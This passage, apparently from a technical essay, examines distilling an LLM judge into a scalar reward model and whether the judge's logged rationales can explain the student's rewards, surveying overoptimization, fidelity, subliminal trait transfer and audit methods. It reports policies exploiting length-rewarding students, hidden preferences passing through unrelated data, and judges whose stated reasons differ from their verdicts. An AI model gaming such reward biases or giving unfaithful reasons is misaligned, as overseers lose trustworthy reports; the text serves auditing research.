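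Random errors alone would not usually make the gold score fall. Suppose the student's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions, and the gold scores have three times the variance of the noise. Each extra point from the student then brings an average of 0.75 gold points, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the student's. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline requires either a different kind of noise or errors that grow under optimization. A student that rewards length would fit the second explanation, since the policy can keep adding words after they stop helping.

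The experiments used GPT-3-era models, so their coefficients shouldn't be applied to current judges and students. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore lack an established formula for how far they can optimize against a student trained on a given number of labels.

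### Similar accuracy, different behaviour

Research on distillation outside reward modeling suggests that a student can be almost as accurate as its teacher and still behave quite differently. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy other image classifiers. In one experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it was capable of copying it perfectly. Such a student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images of handwritten digits, but agreed far less often on a harder set of photographs, even when it was trained on extra images.

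Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which was possible only because they failed to match them exactly. Making the student larger had little effect on its fidelity to the teacher. Stanton and colleagues attribute the problem partly to optimization, since the students didn't fully match their teachers even on the training data. They found similarly low fidelity in students trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

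In *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), a student nearly matched its teacher's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but disagreed with it on almost a fifth of the images. The teacher was right on 73.3 percent of images and the student on 71.8 percent, and they chose the same label for 81.2 percent.

Another of their experiments resembles the medicine example. The task was to tell land birds from water birds, and in the training images the background always matched the bird. The researchers used a teacher they had trained in earlier work to look at the bird and ignore the background. They trained ordinary students on its outputs and tested them on birds in front of the wrong background. Four students with different architectures were right on only 20.5 to 27.5 percent of these images, where guessing would give 50. The students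 couldn't learn which feature the teacher was using from its outputs on the training images, because both features led to the same answer.

Later studies disagree about how much fidelity matters for accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers, although agreement never reached 100 percent. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. It measured agreement by how similar the generated texts were, which may partly explain the difference. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation adds systematic distortions, however strong the teacher is.

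None of these experiments distilled a judge into a scalar reward model. Two models choosing between two answers also have fewer ways to disagree than two models choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the percentages don't apply to judges and reward models. The experiments do show that a student's accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring its fidelity directly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

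A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. The researchers prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes showed the same preference, for example answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

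Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and the student shared a base model. They observed it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and other researchers later reproduced it in a small Gemma model. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is correct, the risk depends on both the base model and how developers train the student.

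Some distilled reward models do share a base model with their judge, such as Taobao's student, which starts from the judge's own weights. However, the students in these experiments learned from text the teacher wrote, whereas most reward models learn only from labels, which carry far less information. RM-Distiller is closer to the experiments because its student also learns to predict the judge's answers, but neither of its judges shares a base model with the student. If a judge did pass on an unwanted preference in this way, the student would inherit the error, but the log might not show it, because the judge's rationales would not have to mention the preference.

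## Whether the judge's logged reasons can explain the student's rewards

Suppose the new answer that earned 3.1 is 310 words long and gives the correct dose. Someone at the company searches the log for similar questions and finds forty rationales, most of which prefer an answer because its dose is right. It is tempting to conclude that the new answer earned 3.1 for the same reason. That conclusion depends on four premises:

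1. The rationale explains why the judge gave its verdict on a labelled pair.
2. The student reproduces that verdict.
3. The student does so for the reason given in the rationale.
4. What holds for the labelled pairs also holds for the new answers that the student scores during reinforcement learning.

### Testing the premises

In the company's original pair, the judge wrote that the dose in answer 1 was dangerous. Premise 1 holds if correcting that dose would have weakened the judge's preference for answer 2. Judges often fail tests of this kind. For example, invented dates changed GPT-4o's choices, but it didn't mention them in its reasons. Wang and colleagues also found that a judge with no incentive to get the final verdict right gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. A log from such a judge could contain sensible rationales that explain none of the labels. The company still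 has its judge, so it can at least test premise 1 one pair at a time.

Premise 2 is easier to check, because the company only has to score the logged answers with the student. It holds for the original pair, where answer 2 scores 2.3 and answer 1 scores 0.8, but it can often fail on other pairs. On at least 34.6 percent of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, GPT-4o was right and its plain student was wrong. A rationale for one of those pairs would support the answer the student ranked lower.

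Agreement on the verdict doesn't establish premise 3. A student that gives one point per hundred words also scores the original answers 0.8 and 2.3, and it gives the new 310-word answer 3.1. The bird classifiers described earlier had the same problem, because the teacher relied on the bird but the students relied mostly on the background.

The same thing can happen in the traditional safety classifiers described earlier, which never see the guidelines behind their labels. OpenAI explains that such a classifier has to infer the guidelines from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. More than one rule may fit the examples. If every answer in the company's data that warns about kidney disease also warns about liver disease, a student could learn to reward either warning or both. The student was trained on neither the guidelines nor the log, so the company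 can't safely cite either as the reason for a reward. To find out which warning the student rewards, someone has to change the answers and score them again.

Premise 4 can fail even if the student learned about doses. It may have learned that "4 grams" is a good answer for the medicines in its training data, which wouldn't help it score answers about a medicine whose limit is 20 milligrams. More generally, the labelled pairs don't determine how a student will score unfamiliar answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. The models disagreed on other data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, and the disagreement grew as a policy was optimized against one of them.

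The disagreement can be large even between models that share most of their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on top of the same frozen language model, using the same preference data. The variance of the ten rewards for a single prompt and answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points. Constant offsets between the models did not explain the spread, although differences in scale might explain part of it.

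Suppose the company had trained ten students in this way, and the new answer scored 3.1 with one and 1.1 with another. Nothing in the log could explain the difference, because the log would be the same for both students.

### Replacing the rationales with nonsense

A simple thought experiment shows how little the text of the log has to do with the student. Let D be the data that the student trains on: the prompts, the answers and the labels, in a fixed order. Let z be the random seed, which settles every random choice in training, and let E be the stored rationales. Training is a procedure that takes D and z and returns a student:

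student = Train(D, z)

Suppose we replace every rationale in E with random words, so that the log no longer discusses doses, but keep the labels, filtering, data order and seed the same. D and z don't change, so training returns exactly the same student. It gives every answer the same score as before, including 3.1 for the new one.

In terms of probability, once D is known, E adds nothing about the student:

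P(student | D, E) = P(student | D)

The rationales can still be useful to a reader despite this equation. Someone who has the log but not the data could learn that many of the questions concern doses, and could make reasonable guesses about the student from that. Even someone who has both might prefer reading a hundred rationales to comparing a hundred pairs of answers. But the rationales reveal things about the student only by describing the data and the labels, and they don't record anything that happened inside the student.

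The argument assumes that the student trains only on prompts, answers and labels. It fails if the rationales enter training in some other way.

The judge's logged reasons can affect the student if the training loss includes them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students learned to write out a teacher's reasoning, which the researchers had rewritten to make it less useful for training. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 30.1 to 5.9 percent for a student with 1 billion parameters and from 57.7 to 8.6 percent for one with 3 billion.

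The loss can also use visual explanations instead of text. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added a term that rewards a student for basing its decision on the same parts of an image as its teacher. On birds in front of the wrong background, this raised the accuracy of the four students described earlier from 20.5–27.5 percent to 32.2–37.8 percent. The students still did worse than guessing, but their reasons had moved closer to the teacher's.

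Rationales can also be part of the student's input. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes designs in which one model writes a rationale and a scalar reward model uses it as input to produce a score. Replacing that rationale with nonsense could change the score directly.

Last, the rationales can affect the student's rewards through the choice of data. If the company discards every pair whose rationale gives tone as the main reason, replacing the rationales with nonsense would change which pairs it keeps. Similarly, in RM-Distiller, the judge's written criticism guides the repair of the rejected answer. In both cases the text affects D, but replacing the text after D is fixed has no further effect.

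Even when the student is trained on the text, the text may not explain what the student does. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared students trained on correct reasoning steps with students trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers. In one comparison, the first group answered 82.0 percent of questions correctly and the second 79.3 percent. The incorrect steps were in the training loss, but they can't soundly explain how the second group got so many answers right.

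### When the student averages several rationales

A second argument applies even if every rationale in the log is faithful and the student learns its task perfectly. When the judge's rationales and verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, the student can't know which rationale led to a given label. The best it can do is learn how often each verdict occurs:

p(verdict | answer) = sum over rationales of p(rationale | answer) × p(verdict | answer, rationale)

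Z-Reward trains the student to match the teacher's score distributions, which depend on rationales the student never sees. The KL loss, averaged over the possible rationales, is lowest when the student's probability for each score equals the average of the teacher's probabilities for that score.

Suppose an answer about a medicine gives the correct dose but doesn't mention kidney disease. In half of its attempts, the judge writes that this omission could cause harm and gives the answer a 2. In the other half, it writes that the dose is correct and clearly explained, and gives a 4. A student trained on score distributions learns to assign 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss against either verdict is log 2, or 0.69, and more training can't reduce the average. Its reward is the mean score, 3.

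A student trained to predict a single score also learns to predict 3, because that gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting 2 or 4 would give an average of 2.

The judge never gave this answer a 3, and neither rationale supports that score. If the judge scored the answer only once, the log contains just one of the two rationales, which would explain a reward of 2 or 4 but not the student's 3. At most, we could say that the judge tends to give one of two reasons, about equally often, and that the student's reward lies between the two resulting scores.

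In practice, a judge usually reads each training answer once, and the student averages over answers it treats as similar, which has a similar effect. The student can also average preferences. If the judge picks answer A for its dose in 60 percent of attempts and answer B for its tone in the other 40 percent, the student's best score gap is 0.41. That gap would normally suggest a narrow win, even if the judge describes a decisive win in every rationale.

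The argument is weak when the judge's attempts agree. Nearly every rationale about a dangerous overdose will probably mention the overdose, and averaging many copies of the same reason does no harm. The argument matters most for contested answers, whose rewards people are also likely to question.

Jin and colleagues want the student to reproduce only the teacher's judgments, so they wouldn't regard the averaging as a defect. For training an image generator, an average score of 3 may well be more useful than a 2 or a 4 that depends on which rationale the teacher happened to write. Their comparison of reward models describes the student's reasoning as "internalized", which might suggest that the student repeats the teacher's steps without writing them down, though the loss doesn't require this. Elsewhere, they say that the student internalizes the effect of the reasoning on the score distribution,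 a more modest claim that fits the method better.

### Rationales as legislative history

The best argument for using the log to explain the student's rewards is that the judge's written reasons can change its verdicts, which become the student's training labels. If the judge had treated 6 grams as a safe daily limit, it would have written different rationales, chosen different answers and produced a different student.

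The replacement argument is compatible with this defence. It involves replacing the rationales after the labels are fixed, whereas the defence concerns what happened before then. Replacing them while the judge was still working might have changed some of the labels.

On this view, the log resembles a statute's legislative history, the committee reports and debates before the vote. Only the text that passed has legal force, but a court may still read the history to learn what problem a provision was meant to solve. Similarly, the company can read the log to learn why its training data favour some answers over others.

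This is a good reason to keep the log, but the comparison also shows the log's limits. Legislators can vote for the same bill for different reasons, some of which they never state in public. Labels can also carry influences that no rationale mentions. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden preference could reach a policy that received only the judge's scores.

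A court can consider a committee report when it applies a statute to a new case, but the student scores a new answer without access to the judge's log. It uses only what it learned from the labels, so if it learned to prefer long answers, the log's discussion of doses has no effect on the reward.

### Explaining one model with another

Instead of relying on old rationales, the company could run the judge on the new answer. The rationale would then address that answer, but it would still come from the judge rather than the student that scored it. Researchers have argued for years about whether one model can explain another's output this way.

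Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to building a second, simpler model to explain a model that nobody can understand. Rudin writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because a second model that matched the first completely would make the first unnecessary. If the second model matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any particular explanation.

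Rudin considers it a more important problem that two models can make almost identical predictions from completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and that ProPublica should not have concluded that the two models used the same important features. In the medicine example, dose corresponds to race and length to criminal history.

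The judge's log is weaker evidence about how the student scores answers than the explanations Rudin criticizes. Researchers fit those explanation models to the outputs of the model being explained, so they can measure how often the two agree. The judge wrote its log before the student existed, and the rationales in it don't predict a score for a new answer, so there is nothing to compare with the student's score of 3.1.

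Rudin proposes calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Even those names would be too strong for the log, which summarizes the judge's verdicts, not the student's scores.

Several philosophers have replied that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

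These results suggest a fair test for the log. One group of people would read the rationales, another would read only the answers and labels, and both would then predict how the student scores new answers. If the first group did better, the rationales would have improved their understanding of the student, even if none described the student's calculations. The first group might also do worse, since frequent remarks about doses could lead readers to expect the student's scores to depend on doses even if they don't. The explanations in the medical studies came from methods designed to describe the model being predicted, but the log contains a different model's rationales, so we can't assume the log would help too.

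Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that good explanations may contain falsehoods, but applies an account of idealization on which a simplification may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. For example, the ideal gas law falsely treats gas particles as if they never interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the Dutch health institute later dropped the assumption.

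Under this rule, the log can omit length if length has almost no effect on the student's scores. If the effect is large, the log omits what a reader needs to know. A reader can't tell from the log which is the case. Sullivan finds that the leading methods for explaining models often violate this rule, even though they work from the model's own behaviour.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, likewise defends approximate explanations in science, provided that researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. Oh and Jin (2026) narrow this claim in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They consider a scientist who has a model that reliably predicts a natural phenomenon and an explanation that faithfully describes the model. They argue that the scientist still can't conclude that the phenomenon works the way the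 model does, since the explanation describes only the model, and the model is reliable only in predicting outcomes. This would be true even if both were perfect, because "tracking, however reliable, does not require shared structure".

The company's inference runs in the opposite direction, from the judge's reasons to the student that imitates it, but it has the same gap. A faithful rationale describes the judge, and high fidelity means that the student's scores follow the judge's verdicts. Neither establishes that the student works like the judge, so premise 3 needs its own evidence even if premises 1 and 2 hold. Oh and Jin allow that such a chain can suggest hypotheses if outside evidence supports them, and this reasonably describes what the log can do.

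### The data, the student's tendencies and a single reward

Much of the disagreement about the log arises because people want it to explain different things. Hatherley and colleagues use Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. A model has *training opacity* when experts can't say how its training data produced its weights, and *inference opacity* when they can't say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. The log is relevant to training opacity, while the question about the 3.1 concerns inference opacity.

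The log is most useful for explaining the training data. The judge's rationale is a direct, though not always faithful, explanation of why answer 2 beat answer 1 in the training set, and it can also expose mistakes in the labels. But knowing where a label came from doesn't reveal what the student learned from it, so training remains partly opaque.

The log provides hypotheses about the student's general tendencies, but the number of rationales that mention a reason is a poor measure of how much that reason affects the student's scores. Suppose 6,000 rationales cite a correct dose as the deciding reason and none cites length, but the answer with the correct dose is also the longer one in 5,400 of those pairs. A student that only counts words would agree with the judge on 90 percent of them. The log helps identify the other 600 pairs, in which the judge chose a shorter answer for its dose.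 If the student ranks most of those correctly, it must be responding to something other than length, and the dose becomes a more plausible explanation.

The judge's log can't explain an individual reward. Even if tests show that the student usually rewards correct doses, it may have scored this answer highly for its length, its headings or a familiar phrase. The company can accurately report that the judge often cited correct doses, that the student learned from the judge's labels and that the new answer gives a correct dose. But only tests on the student can show whether the dose had anything to do with the reward of 3.1.

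## What can still be audited after distillation

The company still has the log, the judge and the student, even though it can't look up the reason for the reward of 3.1. It can use them to correct the training labels, measure how often the student disagrees with the judge, and run experiments on a single score.

### Checking the labels

The log records the judge's stated reason for each label, so an audit can start by reading those reasons. Suppose a pharmacist searches the rationales about a medicine with a daily limit of 4 grams and finds 240 in which the judge treated 6 grams as safe. The company adds the correct limit to the judge's prompt, has the judge compare those pairs again, replaces the labels that change, and trains a new student. Flipping all 240 labels would be a mistake, because the judge may have preferred some of those answers for other sound reasons.

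This audit finds only inherited errors that appear in the judge's rationales. It misses a label that the judge based on length but justified with a sensible remark about the dose. It also can't check labels that have no rationale, including millions in Skywork's data.

Adding a criterion to a judge takes only an extra sentence in its prompt, such as a rule that answers about doses must mention kidney disease. OpenAI relies on this flexibility when it launches a model, often starting with strict safety guidelines and adjusting them as it learns about the risks in use.

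Updating a student to follow new guidelines about kidney disease takes more work than correcting a fact. The company can't use the log to find the affected pairs, because a judge that nobody asked about kidney disease had little reason to mention it. The judge therefore has to reread every pair about medicines under the new guidelines. If few of the stored answers mention kidney disease, the company also needs new answers, because the student can't learn a distinction that its training pairs don't contain. The company then has to train a new student, whose scores may not be comparable with the old one's.

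Both kinds of correction depend on records that the training itself doesn't use:

| Record | What the company needs it for |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and sampling settings | Repeating a judgment, and telling a changed verdict from a changed judge |
| The full prompt, with the rubric or principle used for that pair | Telling a misapplied criterion from a bad one |
| The rationale and verdict for each order of the answers | Seeing whether a label of 0.6 came from two mild preferences or two opposite ones |
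| Every filtering decision, including the discarded pairs | Knowing which rationales belong to pairs that the student trained on |
| A link from each label to every student trained on it | Finding the students, and the rewards, that a wrong label may have affected |
| The student's base model, data order and random seed | Retraining with only the corrected labels changed |

### Judging a sample of new answers

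The student can be wrong even if the labels are correct, so the company also has to compare the student with the judge on answers the policy is writing now. For each sampled answer, the company picks another answer to the same question, has the judge compare the two in both orders, and checks whether the student ranks them the same way. The judge has to write rationales only for the sample, so this takes far less compute than using the judge for every reward.

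The number of checks limits what the company can conclude. If the student and the judge disagree on a share p of the rewards, the chance of finding no disagreement in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For 1,000 checks:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A thousand checks with no disagreements would still be compatible with about 30,000 disagreements in a run of 10 million rewards. After n checks with no disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering the bound to 300 disagreements in that run would take about 100,000 clean checks.

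The calculation also assumes that the sample covers the whole run. The policy keeps changing, so checks from the first day are weak evidence about the last. In some experiments in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a stronger model graded 100 of the policy's answers after every 50 training steps. A hundred checks without a disagreement give an upper bound of 3 percent on the disagreement rate at that stage, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a rare error. Measuring the correlation between the two models' scores cleanly took around 1,000 samples.

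Purely random sampling is inefficient because the answers the student overrates are likely to have high scores. Suppose the student overrates 20,000 of the 10 million answers, and all of them are among the 100,000 that scored furthest above the other answers to the same question. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten answers from that top group, about two of them overrated, and would have a 14 percent chance of containing no overrated answers. If the company took half its sample from the top group, it would find about 100 overrated answers. To estimate the overall error rate, it would then have to weight each group's results by the group's size, since a 20 percent error rate in 1 percent of the answers adds only 0.2 percentage points to it.

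Each check also produces a new rationale, but the rationale explains only the judge's preference. If the judge prefers an answer for its dose and the student prefers it for its length, the check would record agreement. It would also record agreement if both models preferred an answer with a dangerous dose, so a pharmacist should read part of the sample as well.

### The edit test

The judge's new rationale does name a feature that the company can test on the student. Suppose the judge praises the 310-word answer for its correct dose. The company changes only the dose and scores the answer again. It then goes back to the original, changes only an unrelated feature, such as length, and scores that version:

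effect of dose = r(original) − r(original with a wrong dose)

effect of length = r(original) − r(original with 150 words cut)

A student that gives one point per hundred words would score these versions 3.1 and 1.6, so the dose would have an effect of 0 and length an effect of 1.5. A student that responds mainly to the dose might score them 1.0 and 3.0, so the dose would have an effect of 2.1 and length an effect of 0.1. This audit comes closest of all to answering the original question about the 3.1, and an outside evaluator can run it just by submitting answers and reading the scores.

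The second edit is needed because a student's score may change after any edit to the text. A drop of 0.5 after changing the dose means little if removing a polite closing sentence also lowers the score by 0.5.

Changing one number by hand is easy, but shortening an answer usually requires a language model, which tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE*, using film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for the effect of changing the first letter.

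Their solution is to rewrite the text twice, the second time restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

effect = average of r(rewritten, with the feature) − r(rewritten, without the feature)

When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the review still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. The method is valid if the unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score regardless of the feature. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

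The correction matters for claims about length. Reber and colleagues found much larger length effects when they simply compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they used their method. They suggest that the reported length bias may come mainly from such comparisons. Long answers in a dataset may differ from short ones in many ways besides length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewriting to test four scalar reward models and three language models acting as judges. They exaggerated one feature at a time and also asked people to compare the versions. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time, not far above chance, but the version with list formatting 89.5 percent of the time. People also liked lists, so the scalar models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of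 those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

Some of this seems to come from the training labels. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Nobody would notice such a slight imbalance by reading individual labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled as worse, which lowered the models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

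*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether a language model's stated reasons explain a reward model's scores. The researchers gave GPT-4o two answers that the reward model had already ranked and asked it for features that might explain the ranking. Another model then added each feature to the lower-scored answer and removed it from the higher-scored one. A feature passed if adding it raised the first answer's score and removing it lowered the other's.

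| Reward model | GPT-4o's features that passed both edits (%) | Features from trained explainers that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 35.0 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 42.9–45.3 |

He and colleagues trained the explainers in the last column on the reward models' own reactions to earlier edits, but more than half of their features still failed. Some failures may be due to the edits, because the researchers compared each rewritten answer with the original instead of using the double rewrite. Still, GPT-4o was asked to explain the reward model's ranking and was told which answer had won, whereas a judge's rationale only justifies the judge's own verdict. The company therefore has no reason to assume the judge's rationale would do better.

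The tested features were useful for repairing the reward model. He et al. found six superficial features that RM-Mistral-7B seemed to reward, including padding and polished wording, and fine-tuned the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of them. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so targeting the features explains only part of the gain.

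*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a related method that uses rankings instead of score changes. It sorts edited answers by whether they reverse the model's preference between two answers. If making the dose wrong reverses the preference and shortening the text doesn't, the ranking depends on the dose, at least for that pair.

These tests cover only features that somebody thought to change. Some features are also hard to separate. For example, making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. A result for one answer may not hold for another, especially one about an unfamiliar medicine.

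### Tracing a score to training pairs

The company might also want to know which labelled pairs led the student to give the new answer 3.1. It could remove one pair, retrain the student and see how the score changed, but repeating this for many thousands of pairs would be far too expensive. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It measures how fast some quantity f, such as the student's score for an answer, would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

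influence of example i on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on example i)

The gradient of the loss describes how example i changes the student's weights. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse adjusts the change for how much moving the weights would raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient of f converts the resulting change in weights into a change in the score. Since rewards have no natural zero, a sensible choice of f is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. The company could rank all its training pairs by their influence on that difference and look up the rationales for the top ones.

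Published work on reward models has mostly used influence functions to find bad labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 human comparisons after flipping 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers. They set f to the model's loss on a separate set of pairs in which the better answer was concise, and treated training pairs that increased this loss as suspicious. A randomly chosen flipped pair ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one about 80 percent of the time. For labels flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71 percent. Other ranking methods reached about 60 percent, and guessing would give 50.

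The method also worked on the original labels. People reviewed the 100 most suspicious pairs and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This would give the company an efficient way to decide which rationales a pharmacist should read first.

Min and colleagues had to approximate the calculation heavily because the full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute. They compressed each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences then took about 92 seconds. The approximation may get worse for larger models. The results also depend on the comparison set. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the 80 percent fell to 62. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) had to reduce its problem further, to about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries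 without the original posts.

Even an exact influence calculation wouldn't show that a retrieved rationale is the student's reason. The calculation doesn't use the rationales, so replacing them with random words would leave the ranking of the pairs unchanged. If the ten most influential pairs all have rationales about correct doses, but the answer with the correct dose is also the longer one in every pair, an edit test could show whether the student rewards correct doses or length, which the rationales couldn't.

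Some causes of a score aren't in the labelled pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

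Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank early in training and then stabilized without disappearing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The experiment used one-word answers, which are far from medical advice, but it isolates the base model as a cause. Neither a label audit nor an influence function would reveal the base model's effect, because both cover only the preference data.

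### Looking inside the student

Someone with access to the student's weights can study the hidden states from which it computes a score, though few of the individual numbers in them can be interpreted on their own. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

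In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the hidden states of reward models they had built from safety data. They looked for features much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept 32. In a separate check of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings in more than 80 percent of cases.

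To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs. Flipping the labels of a few top-ranked pairs made newly trained reward models much worse at safety but barely affected their scores on ordinary chat. Removing some of the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety. The features therefore identify pairs that matter for safety training. But the researchers changed the training data rather than the features inside the model, so the experiment doesn't establish that those features produced any particular reward.

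*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature that responds to mathematical symbols and another that responds to words such as "think" and "remember", but also to common function words. Here too, the paper presents the features as ones a practitioner can inspect and does not claim that they cause the model's reasoning.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the features determine the score directly:

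r = sum over features i of (activation of feature i) × (weight of feature i)

An auditor can list exactly how much each feature added to a reward, and this arithmetic is faithful by construction. Lowering a feature's weight reduces its contribution everywhere. The features' names are less certain, because GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. One feature, called "Ethical considerations", covers privacy, respect and responsible communication. The list can also be long. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, up to 192 of the 65,536 features in the 8-billion-parameter version can contribute to a single reward. The company couldn't add this structure to its existing student without retraining it.

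Changing a model's internal activations gives more direct evidence of what causes its scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) identified individual neurons whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question. These neurons made up less than 2 percent of each model, mostly in its early layers. During scoring, the researchers fixed each one at its median value so that its activity no longer varied with the answer.

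In one example, FsfairX preferred a well-formatted but false explanation of why leaves change colour. Fixing the neurons reversed that preference, though the two scores had differed by less than 0.02. The average effects were small. When the better of two answers was the shorter one, the intervention raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. Subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the intervention raised another model's accuracy from 45.7 to 47.6 percent but lowered FsfairX's from 49.8 to 49.0. The selected neurons evidently account for only part of these biases, so an auditor who found them inactive couldn't conclude that length had no effect on a score.

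### Repairing the student with written feedback

Once an audit shows that the student has gone wrong, the company can collect new judgments of the policy's current answers and train the student on them. Ye and Benton tested whether written feedback makes this repair more effective. A strong model stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed critique of each answer and scoring it from 0 to 100. They trained the policy against a weaker reward model, collected new critiques from the strong model, updated the weaker model, and continued training.

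Ye and Benton used two tasks that no program can check. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert that scored them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. To set a target, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

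| How the weaker reward model learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
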